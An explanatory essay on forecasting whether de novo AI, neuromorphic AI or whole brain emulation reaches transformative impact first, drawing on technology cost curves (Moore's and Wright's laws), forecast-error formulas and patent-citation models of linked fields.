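# Forecasting which route to transformative AI arrives first

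## What are the routes, and what does it mean for one to arrive first?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence, of any design, that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most work towards it today is machine learning, in which engineers write programs that learn from data without copying any particular brain. In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain in detail and run a model of it on a computer. Neuromorphic AI is between the two and borrows some of the brain's design. Each route needs several technologies to mature. Some of those technologies have long records of falling cost or rising performance, so one idea is to use these records to forecast which route will arrive first.

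The question is older than the current boom in machine learning. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would follow if people learned to copy their minds into computers before they learned to make human-level AI. He expected the copies to multiply quickly and wages to fall. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, held a workshop on whether such copying was feasible. The workshop led to a detailed plan, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which divided the project into scanning a brain, translating the scans into a model and simulating the model. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed to estimate dates from progress in scanning and computing, partly to judge the risk that another technology, such as AI, would arrive before emulation. They thought emulation had the better-defined goal at the time, since nobody had a clear measure of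 how far AI was from success.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated the order of arrival as a strategic question, asking which order would be preferable and whether work on one route speeds up another. That September, in an article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that several paths should eventually lead to human-level machine intelligence, "but we don't know which of them will get there first". *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) maps the technologies behind three of the paths.

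### How each would be built

De novo AI is AI that people design and train without copying a particular brain. Today's programmers write much less of the intelligence than is suggested by Eth's one-line description, in which programmers conceive the algorithms that yield intelligence. They choose the structure of a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and feed it enormous amounts of text, images and other data. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers after each batch to improve the network's predictions. Further training rewards the network for completing tasks. Machine learning has turned out closer to brute computational force than to mathematical design from first principles, two paths that Bostrom distinguished in 2014. He hoped for mathematical design because developers would then understand what they had made.

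Neuromorphic AI would start from neuroscience. Researchers might work out, say, how circuits in the cortex learn a new category from two or three examples, and then write a program that uses the same trick while ignoring most of the biology. The border with de novo AI is blurred. When Bostrom listed what people already knew about the brain's workings, he named three things: it is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement, and it handles perception in a hierarchy. Plenty of machine learning systems now have all three features. On a generous reading, then, neuromorphic AI is already here and a forecaster could declare it the winner. The more useful convention follows the habit that Eth described, of treating de novo AI as an extension of existing machine learning, and keeps "neuromorphic" for systems that take important features from the study of actual brains. (Engineers also use the word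 for a kind of computer chip. Such a chip is hardware and not a route.)

Whole brain emulation is the most literal of the three routes. In the version Bostrom described in The Conversation, technicians would freeze a brain or turn it to a glass-like solid, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices through an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would trace the neurons from slice to slice to produce the connectome, the complete map of their connections. Programmers would add a mathematical model of how each type of neuron behaves and run the whole structure on a large computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds a stage before the slicing, in which researchers record neurons at work in a living brain, because they cannot tell from a wiring map alone how strongly or how often the cells fire. It also adds a final stage, connecting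 the model to a simulated or robotic body so that it can sense and move.

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that builders could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They would need only a list of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, and intelligent behaviour would follow, the two argued. The argument assumes that somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions there is a level of detail at which a modeller can replace everything smaller with a simple summary. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation. A computer emulator works in a similar way, reproducing the bits in a machine's memory and ignoring the currents in its transistors. If brains have no such level, they wrote, emulation is infeasible.

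| Route | What the builders copy | Main needs besides hardware |
|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | No particular brain | AI research |
| Neuromorphic AI | Some principles of how brains work | Neuroscience, mostly concepts |
| Whole brain emulation | One brain, in detail | Neuroscience, mostly details, and ways to scan and record brains |

Some cases fall in between. Eth places a model of a generic human brain, not copied from any particular person, between the last two rows. Bostrom thought crude emulations would come before good ones and would produce a distorted, only roughly human mind.

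### Emulation and simulation

A program can behave like a person without being an emulation of that person. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages, and the model cannot recover the original. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

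The diary model is a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by whatever means. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the causes inside the system, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom put the distinction formally. Let a brain have a state *x*(*t*) at time *t*, and let it receive inputs *I* and produce outputs *O*, so that

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

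Here *f* is the rule that turns one state into the next, and *g* is the rule by which a state produces behaviour. A computer model has its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

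The definition is too demanding if applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that two runs from almost identical starting points drift apart, and parts of a brain are very probably chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's random noise. An emulation that meets this standard may act differently from the original on a given day, but only in ways the original could have acted.

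To tell which route has arrived first, we need to know how people built the system, because its behaviour alone cannot settle the question. A system that convinced a dead man's friends it was him might be an emulation of him or a very good model trained on his diaries, and the second would be a success for de novo AI.

Someone still has to decide how much of the brain a model must include. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the original. A working model of the human cerebral cortex would not qualify, because the cortex holds only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, but such a model might do much of what people want from an emulation. They also define a "minimal brain emulation" by criteria such as accurate wiring, the diversity of cell types and the capacity of connections to change. A model that meets these criteria is only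 a candidate, and its faithfulness to the original has to be measured separately.

### Why hardware is not a contestant

All three routes produce a program that must run on a computer. Of the trends Eth examined, computing hardware was the only major one that every route directly requires. It is therefore an enabler, meaning an advance that a route needs but that is not itself a route. A faster computer can't do a person's job without a trained network or a model of a brain to run. Some older forecasters of AI nearly overlooked this. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, looked for trends that might date the arrival of advanced AI and found mostly estimates of when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. He thought computers might already have reached that point, and that reaching it had little bearing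 on what AI could do.

Sandberg and Bostrom observed in 2008 that mass markets drive computing forward regardless of interest in brain emulation, while brain scanning depends on research budgets and niche uses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain modellers have since moved from specialised supercomputers towards graphics processors, which also run most machine learning. Emulation and de novo AI now benefit from much the same hardware improvements.

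A shared input can still favour one route over another. Eth expects emulation to need more computing than neuromorphic AI, because an emulation has to reproduce biological detail that a neuromorphic design can leave out. If so, a decade of slow progress in chips would delay emulation more. In de novo AI, more computing can also make up for less insight. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, illustrates this with curves showing which combinations of hardware and algorithm quality perform equally well. Emulation allows a little of this substitution, because modellers who are unsure which biological details matter can simulate more of them, but extra computing cannot replace a missing brain scan.

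### What counts as arriving

Karnofsky defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Readers tend to picture something smaller. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser blamed this on popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

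*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to bring about change on that scale. Anyone who wants to say which route came first has to choose something more definite to look for, and that choice can determine the answer.

The easiest test of arrival to pass is a working demonstration. Sandberg and Bostrom define several levels of success for emulation, and the first that involves a running model requires only some of the basic activity typical of a brain, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. An emulation of a human brain that ran for a few seconds, showed those waves and then broke down would pass. It would be a famous experiment but would not change how anyone works. Their roadmap also runs from worms and insects through mice and larger mammals to humans, and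 models that span the whole brain of a fruit fly already exist, so "the first whole brain emulation" is ambiguous unless the species is specified.

Human-level performance is a harder test, and the two main routes would approach it differently. Higher levels on the same scale include an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning, one that keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills, and one that can hold down a normal human job. An emulation would tend to gain these abilities together, because the brain it copies has them together. De novo AI acquires abilities unevenly, and may be far better than people at one task while still worse at another. Under Karnofsky's definition, AI could transform society while lacking many human abilities, for instance by greatly speeding up scientific research. A test that requires everything a person can do therefore favours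 emulation more than a test based on effects on society does.

Price also matters, because nobody will hire an emulated accountant who costs a million dollars an hour, even one who works at a human level. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run slower than a living brain if computing power was scarce. They also thought early emulations might need more detailed simulation than later ones, because nobody would yet know what to leave out. Both would make them expensive. Eth points out that the emulation economy in Hanson's later book begins only when renting an emulation is generally cheaper than paying a person for the same work. The price has to fall a long way after the first emulation to reach that point, and another form of AI could arrive in the meantime.

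Transformative AI is defined by its large social effects, and it is hardest to say when those have arrived. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites two economic yardsticks for advanced AI. One is $100 billion in profits, from a definition that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly share. The other is growth in the world economy of 10% a year, from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The profits would be easy to observe, but a company can earn $100 billion without transforming society. Growth of 10% a year would also be easy to observe, but it might come years after the technology that caused it, and by then several kinds of AI might have contributed.

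The best of these tests for comparing routes is probably a version of one Karnofsky proposed. AI passes if it can do the tasks behind most full-time jobs, or over half of the world's wages, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people. Karnofsky fixed the list of jobs as of 2016 so that the test would stay the same as work changed. The test applies in the same way to a trained network and an emulated brain, and an observer could check it without waiting decades for the consequences. But it could miss a system that transforms the world through science or weapons while most people keep their jobs, so Karnofsky listed those cases separately.

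Suppose researchers run a human emulation for a few seconds, de novo AI undercuts human wages five years later, and emulations do so twenty years after that. Emulation came first if the test is demonstration, but de novo AI came first if the test is price, so two forecasters who bet on opposite outcomes could both claim to have won.

### Dates and order

A forecast of dates gives the chance that something happens by a certain year, while an order forecast gives the chance that one thing happens before another. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years is a forecast of dates and doesn't specify a route. In the expert survey that Bostrom cited in 2014, respondents gave even odds that by 2050 machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A good and affordable emulation would fit that description, so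 it would be a mistake to treat the survey as a forecast for de novo AI alone and compare its date with a separate forecast for emulation to see which comes first.

A forecaster can be confident about the order in which two technologies will arrive without knowing the dates. For example, someone may have no idea whether de novo AI is ten or sixty years away and still be fairly sure that it will precede emulation, perhaps because they think anything that delays AI research would delay brain scanning at least as much. Conversely, careful estimates for two technologies may each spread over thirty years and overlap for most of that span. Such estimates help a good deal in predicting when each technology will arrive but hardly at all in predicting which will come first.

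A forecast of the order also has to allow for the chance that one of the technologies never arrives. If brains turn out to have no convenient level of detail at which to copy them, de novo AI will be first whenever it arrives. The order doesn't show how long the lead is, which might be six months or half a century.

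## Can past trends predict which of two technologies gets there first?

The first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use two years later, on a satellite. Between 1956 and 2013, the price of solar modules (the panels, without wiring or installation) fell by a factor of about 2,330, while electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses this contrast to ask whether cost trends are consistent enough to forecast from. If they are, a forecaster can extend the trends of two technologies and estimate which will reach its target sooner.

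### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Other researchers then found steady percentage improvement in many products that have nothing to do with computing, usually at much slower rates, so forecasters now use "Moore's law" in a generalised sense. If *p*(*t*) is the cost of one unit of a technology in year *t*, then

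*p*(*t*) = *p*(0) × e^(*μt*),

where *p*(0) is the cost in the starting year and *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. With *μ* = −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves in about seven years. On a logarithmic scale the costs lie on a straight line.

Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes in the 1930s, tied improvement to production instead of time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

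*p* = *c* × *x*^*ω*.

Here *x* is cumulative production, *c* is a constant, and *ω* is a negative number that differs between technologies. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) put *ω* at −0.38 for solar modules in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* Each doubling of cumulative production therefore multiplies the price by 2^(−0.38), or about 0.77, a fall of about 23%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

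The laws have different implications for anyone who wants to change which technology arrives first. If governments doubled the number of solar panels they bought each year, the price would fall faster under Wright's law but no faster under Moore's. If Wright's law holds because production causes costs to fall, a rich enough buyer could make a technology arrive sooner by ordering more of it.

### How the laws did on past data

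In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the laws using a dataset they assembled, the Performance Curve Database. A performance curve records a technology's cost or performance over time or over cumulative production. They used 62 curves, for technologies from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of unbroken data. They tested the laws by hindcasting. They fitted each law to the data up to some past year, forecast the costs of later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs, then repeated this for every year the records allowed.

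They tested six laws. Moore's law uses only the date. Wright's law uses cumulative production, and they also tested a version of it with a one-year delay. Goddard's law uses the current year's production, on the theory that progress comes purely from economies of scale. A formula by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combines cumulative and annual production, and one by Nordhaus combines cumulative production and time.

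Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons, and the Sinclair formula did worse over long ones. Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's formula from the final comparison because it fitted the past well but forecast badly, which suggests it was flexible enough to fit noise in the old data. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different kind of forecast, whether the frontier of a capability will advance in a given year. It tests each model on 2,393 predictions covering 2005 to 2023. In most years, a model that used only four facts about each frontier's history did better than one that also used twenty indicators of the products on the market. The larger model was also overconfident when it predicted a high chance of an advance.

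Nagy and colleagues measured how error grows with the forecast horizon by taking the square root of the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. This root was already large for short forecasts and rose in a straight line by about 0.025 for every extra year, which they describe as 2.5% a year. Their forecast for solar power shows the size of the errors more clearly. From data ending in 2009, they expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a likely error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a likely error of a factor of about five.

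Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws used to forecast them. Beer, sodium, sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

### Why the two laws forecast almost alike

Forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws usually miss in the same direction and by about the same amount, which Lafond and colleagues confirmed on 51 technologies. This happens because production tends to grow exponentially, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate *g* while cost changes at a steady rate *μ*, then cost must follow Wright's law with exponent *ω* = *μ*/*g*. For solar modules, *μ* is −0.121 and *g* is 0.318, so *ω* is −0.38, the same value Lafond and colleagues got by estimating it directly. Cumulative production is also a running total, which smooths out good and bad years, so on a chart it closely tracks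 time.

Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law in these tests, even though the researchers used the true production figures for the years being forecast, which no real forecaster has. For a forecast that assumes nothing unusual is done, Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate.

The effects of production and time on costs are hard to separate when production grows steadily. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, therefore studied the Second World War, when demand for military products came largely from outside the market and production was only weakly correlated with time. They found that production experience and progress over time contributed roughly equally to lowering costs. Extra spending therefore probably speeds up a technology's progress, but by less than Wright's law alone would suggest.

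Solar power may soon provide another test of whether costs fall with time or with production. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. The median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour if costs depend on time, and $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios if they depend on production. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

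### How wrong a forecast is likely to be

An order forecast needs a measure of error as much as it needs a trend. Nagy and colleagues had fitted a line to each record and treated departures from it as temporary. In Farmer and Lafond's model a shock lasts. If a shortage pushes the price up this year, next year's price starts from the higher level. With *y*(*t*) for the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, the model is

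*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*),

where *μ* is the average yearly change and *n*(*t*) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The forecast itself is very simple: take the latest log cost and add the average yearly change for each year ahead.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because the records showed no statistically significant improvement, which left 53. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* charts the costs of all 66 from 1929 to 2013. The table gives a few of Farmer and Lafond's estimates, including one for a technology they dropped.

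| Technology | Average yearly change in log cost (*μ*) | Standard deviation of yearly change (*K*) | Years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 (a 57% fall) | 0.83 | 13 |
| Transistors | −0.50 (a 39% fall) | 0.24 | 38 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 (a 10% fall) | 0.15 | 34 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 (a 2% fall) | 0.08 | 40 |
| Nuclear electricity (dropped) | +0.13 (a 14% rise) | 0.22 | 20 |

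From the model they derived a formula for the expected size of the error:

E[(*ℰ*/*K̂*)²] = ((*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3)) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The symbols mean the following:

- *ℰ* is the forecast error, the actual log cost minus the forecast log cost.
- *K̂* is the estimate of *K* from past data. Dividing by it puts calm and volatile technologies on the same scale.
- *m* is the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster used to estimate the trend. It has to be greater than 3.
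- *τ* is the number of years ahead.
- E means the average over many forecasts.

The *τ* in the last bracket comes from accumulated future shocks, and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend exactly. The *τ*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated trend. A small error in the slope has little effect on a forecast for next year but a large effect on one for twenty years ahead. A longer record reduces this error. When the horizon is longer than the record, *τ*²/*m* is the larger term. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate *K* as well, and is close to 1 unless the record is short.

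Consider a ten-year forecast of solar module costs, with *K̂* = 0.15. With only five past changes to work from, the formula gives a typical error of 1.16 in log cost, or a factor of 3.2. With 33 past changes, the error drops to 0.56, or a factor of about 1.75.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts, each using only five past changes and reaching up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. When the researchers added this to the model, using one extra number set at 0.63 for every technology, the predicted errors matched the real ones. They chose 0.63 to produce a match, so agreement on the overall size of the errors is weak evidence for the model. The fact that one number worked at twenty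 different horizons is stronger evidence. Beyond about eleven years, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast, though few records are long enough to check.

### When trends bend

These tests cover a few decades at most, and the assumption of a steady rate fails for computing over longer periods. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined storage density, bandwidth and speed of calculation, along with the cost of each. Five of the six records go back to the nineteenth century, the age of punch cards and mechanical calculators. In all six, the doubling time shrank, and the team statistically rejected a constant exponential rate. Someone who had extrapolated the early rate would have expected modern computers much later than they arrived.

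The team could not establish which curve is right. One candidate, a power function, reaches infinity at a definite date, which is physically impossible, so a trend of that kind has to break at some point. Another is two ordinary exponentials in succession with different growth rates, and a third has a growth rate that itself grows exponentially. All three run close together through the historical data and then diverge widely. The comparison also relies on how well the curves fit the past, and Nordhaus's formula is an example of how a good fit can be of little use.

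*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* compares forecasts for six energy technologies, starting from various past years, with the costs observed in 2019. Forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws had ranges that contained the true cost much more often than experts' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because policies and markets changed across the whole energy sector. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most of the energy models that inform climate policy also overestimated the cost of renewables. Experts can underestimate costs too, as they did for decades with American nuclear power, which they put at about a third of its real cost.

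Baumgärtner and Farmer report that the random-walk method has so far forecast the costs of renewables well, with actual costs typically falling inside its 95% ranges. That is a fair record for such a simple method, but the ranges are wide.

### From two dates to a chance

In 1980, a kilowatt of solar capacity cost more than ten times as much to build as a kilowatt of wind. By 2022, solar was cheaper, at an average of $985 per kilowatt compared with $1,440 for wind across the countries in Baumgärtner and Farmer's data. Solar investment costs had been falling by about 12% a year and wind's by about 3%. A forecaster in 1980 who looked only at which technology was cheaper at the time would have picked the wrong one for the long run, although nobody then could have been sure that those rates would last.

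Farmer and Lafond showed how to put a probability on such a reversal. They imagined a rival to solar modules that cost a third as much in 2013 and on average got no cheaper. The expected prices cross around 2024, when solar has a 50% chance of being cheaper. By their formula, that chance then rises slowly, reaching only about 78% in 2033 even if the rival's price never moves.

Each route to transformative AI has its own threshold to reach, so we have to compare dates rather than prices. Dividing an error in log cost by the yearly change in log cost gives the error in date. Farmer and Lafond's 2013 forecast for solar modules has a standard deviation of about 1 in log cost by 2030. Solar's log cost falls by 0.10 a year, so the standard deviation in date is about ten years. Transistor prices are more volatile, but their log falls by 0.50 a year, and the same calculation gives a standard deviation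 of only about three years. The price of a fast-improving technology can therefore be hard to predict even when the date at which it becomes affordable is fairly clear.

Suppose, then, that we have a rough date for each of two technologies, A and B, and that the uncertainty about each date follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Write *M*(A) and *M*(B) for the mean arrival times, *σ*(A) and *σ*(B) for their standard deviations, and *ρ* for the correlation between them. The gap, B's arrival time minus A's, is then also normal. Its mean is *M*(B) − *M*(A), and its standard deviation is

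*S* = √(*σ*(A)² + *σ*(B)² − 2*ρσ*(A)*σ*(B)).

B arrives first when the gap is below zero, so

P(B before A) = Φ(−(*M*(B) − *M*(A))/*S*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

In an invented example, we expect A in 6 years, with a standard deviation of 2, and B in 25 years, with a standard deviation of 10. The mean gap is 19 years. If the dates are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is *S* = √(4 + 100), or about 10.2. B arrives first if the gap is below zero, which is 19/10.2, or about 1.86, standard deviations below the mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability of that is about 3%. The table adds a correlation of 0.5, and a second invented case in which A is further off and less certain.

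| Invented case | Mean gap | B first, if independent | B first, with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in 6 years (SD 2), B in 25 (SD 10) | 19 years | 3% | 2% |
| A in 15 years (SD 5), B in 25 (SD 10) | 10 years | 19% | 12% |

B's forecast is unchanged in the second case, but B is six times as likely to come first. Someone who wants to know whether a slow technology might come first should therefore examine the forecast for the fast one closely.

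Positive correlation between the two arrival dates lowers B's chance of coming first. If a recession or a period of low chip prices moves both dates the same way, the gap between them changes less, and B needs it to change a great deal. The energy forecasts that all missed in the same direction show this kind of shared error. The correlation can also be negative, for instance when the technologies compete for the same money. This raises B's chance, which is about 4% in the first case with a correlation of −0.5.

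The bell curve is a convenient assumption, and the choice of curve matters most when the chance is small. In the first case, the bell curve gives B a 0.6% chance of having arrived before today, which is impossible and accounts for about a fifth of B's 3% chance of arriving first. A lognormal distribution rules out past dates and has a longer tail of late ones. With the same means and standard deviations, and independent dates, it lowers B's chance of arriving first from 3% to about 0.3% in the first case, and from 19% to 17% in the second. A forecast of 19% is therefore fairly robust to the choice of curve, but a forecast of 3% means only "a few percent or less".

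All of these numbers assume that both trends lead to their thresholds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A's does not, or at least not until after B has arrived. In those cases B is first (if it arrives at all). B's chance in the first, independent case becomes

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 13%.

Ten of B's thirteen percentage points come from the chance that A's trend fails, which cost curves give almost no help in estimating. People who disagree over whether B deserves 3% or 13% therefore mostly disagree about whether A can work at all. If B might also fail, say with an independent chance of one in five, its share drops to about 10%, and in 2% of cases neither arrives.

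### The last part sets the date

So far we have given each technology a single arrival date. But a route that needs several parts arrives only when its last part does, and that part is called the bottleneck.

A step that needs two strands of work is usually less likely to be on time than either strand alone, which project planners call merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office, gives an example in which two strands each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the step that needs both has only a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6). Similarly, if a route needs three independent parts, each with a 50% chance of being ready by 2045, the whole route has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of being ready by then.

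Needing all three parts also makes the expected date much later. If each part has a mean arrival time of 15 years and a standard deviation of 10, the mean for the route as a whole is about 23 years. Correlation between the parts raises the chance of having all three by 2045. If they depended on exactly the same events and so always arrived together, the chance would be the full 50%, and real projects probably fall somewhere between 12.5% and 50%. If the parts were substitutes, so that any one of them was enough, the chance would be 87.5%.

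It is therefore risky to forecast a route from the part with the best data. The older AI forecasts that Karnofsky found did this with computing. The date when computers become powerful enough is at best the earliest the route could arrive, and another part may take decades longer.

Wind power shows how a single learning curve can hide a part that has stopped improving. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980. The other costs of building a wind farm, including installation and permits, have not fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to put up. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines get. A single curve for wind would have missed this, because falling turbine costs brought down the total while turbines were the main expense. Solar's other costs have fallen as fast as panel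 costs, so they expect no such floor soon.

### What the curves leave out

The curves record cost, but for AI the harder problem is usually knowing what is required. A trend in the price of computing can show when a given amount will cost a million dollars, but not how much a human-level system needs. If experts disagree about that amount by a factor of a thousand, and prices fall as fast as transistor prices did, their estimates of when it becomes affordable will differ by about 14 years. At the rate solar prices fell, the estimates will differ by about 69 years. For some requirements, such as knowing which details of a neuron matter, there may be no unit for measuring progress.

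Young technologies also have hardly any record to extend. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that forecasts using the same learning rate can still differ widely, depending on choices such as whether experience is shared across all designs and regions or counted separately for each. Asking experts about something they can judge is a partial remedy. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts are poor at estimating future costs directly, especially for new technologies. Sievert and colleagues instead asked them how complex a technology's components are and how much each has to be customised, then took learning rates from existing technologies with similar answers. When they checked the method on wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100%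 with actual costs. This is encouraging, but the check covered only technologies that reached the market.

Forecasters who apply trend methods to AI itself usually extrapolate its capabilities or the computing power used to train it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, supports these methods by noting that AI's scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its computing power and data, have held over several orders of magnitude. It also warns that extrapolation assumes trends will continue and cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. Either could reverse the order in which two technologies were forecast to arrive.

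The databases also over-represent successful technologies. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, but included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias in their own set, because it comes from published examples of experience curves. Farmer and Lafond reasonably left out 13 of their 66 technologies because they were studying how improving technologies improve, but a forecaster doesn't know whether an untried route will improve. Those 13 don't give a usable failure rate either, since several are old commodities such as corn, cane sugar and crude oil. A technology that never reached the market has no price to record, so these databases cannot show whether 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that A would fail.

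## How much does progress in one technology depend on another?

People who map brains use neural networks that machine learning researchers developed, and both groups buy the same chips. Extending one technology's cost curve ignores such links. They affect how much the arrival dates of two technologies move together, which is the correlation *ρ* in the formula for B arriving before A. Patents offer one way to measure the links, because each patent cites earlier inventions.

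### What patents show about linked fields

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, studied 9.83 million US patents granted between 1836 and 2017, with over 91 million citations. The patent office sorts patents into about 650 fields. For each year from 1947, the researchers calculated what share of each field's citations went to each other field and what share stayed within it. If 30% of the citations in field 1 go to field 2, field 1 has a link of strength 0.3 to field 2. The link from field 2 back to field 1 may be weaker or absent.

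They then checked whether fields that draw on fast-growing fields also grow fast. They measured growth in the number of patents rather than the number itself, which is easy to predict because a field with many patents this year will usually have many next year. Growth is much more erratic. Fields that cited mostly fast-growing fields in 2000 tended to grow faster over the next ten years. The correlation almost vanished when the researchers shuffled each field's links at random, 1,000 times over.

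To explain this they built a model in which a field produces new knowledge from two ingredients: its own research effort, and the stock of existing knowledge in the fields it cites (including itself). In the long run each field settles at a steady growth rate:

*g*(*i*) = [*αλ*(*i*) + *β* × Σ *W*(*i*,*j*)*g*(*j*)] / [1 − *βW*(*i*,*i*)].

The sum runs over every field *j* other than *i*, and the symbols mean the following:

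- *g*(*i*) is the long-run growth rate of knowledge in field *i*.
- *λ*(*i*) is the growth rate of research effort in that field.
- *W*(*i*,*j*) is the share of field *i*'s citations that go to field *j*, and *W*(*i*,*i*) is the share that stays at home.
- *α* measures the effect of research effort. With 1% more effort, a field produces *α*% more new knowledge.
- *β* measures the effect of existing knowledge. If every stock that a field draws on were 1% larger, the field would produce *β*% more new knowledge. At *β* above 1, growth would speed up without limit.

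Pichler and his co-authors illustrate the model with two fields whose research effort grows by 2% and 5% a year, setting *α* and *β* both to 0.5. If neither field cites the other, knowledge in each grows exactly as fast as research effort. Now let each field divide its citations equally between the two. The equation gives

*g*(1) = [0.01 + 0.25 × *g*(2)] / 0.75 and *g*(2) = [0.025 + 0.25 × *g*(1)] / 0.75,

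and solving the pair gives 2.75% and 4.25%.

| | Field 1 | Field 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without links | 2% | 5% |
| Growth with links | 2.75% | 4.25% |
| Growth with links, after field 1 doubles its research growth to 4% | 4.25% | 4.75% |

The slower field gains from the faster field's discoveries, and extra research in field 1 now helps field 2 as well. The faster field's loss, from 5% to 4.25%, comes partly from how the example is built. Shares have to add up to one, so field 2 can cite field 1 only by relying less on itself, whereas a real field can use a new source of ideas without giving up the old one.

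When the researchers fitted the model to the patent record, they estimated *β* at 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 over ten. If all fields grew at the same rate, 85% to 94% of that growth would come from the growth of accumulated knowledge and the rest directly from growing research effort. For five fields, the estimates implied that research in some other field would help more than research in the field itself. One of them, multipurpose hand tools, relies heavily on patents in diagnosis and surgery.

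A good fit to old data proves little, as Nordhaus's cost formula showed. So Pichler and colleagues estimated the model on data up to 2002, used it to forecast the number of patents in each field from 2003 to 2017, and compared the results with standard forecasts based only on a field's own history. When they gave the model the true future growth rates of a field's neighbours, its percentage error was on average 28 points smaller than that of the standard forecasts. A reduction of that size would cut a 60% error to 32%. Without any information about the future, the average reduction was 20 points.

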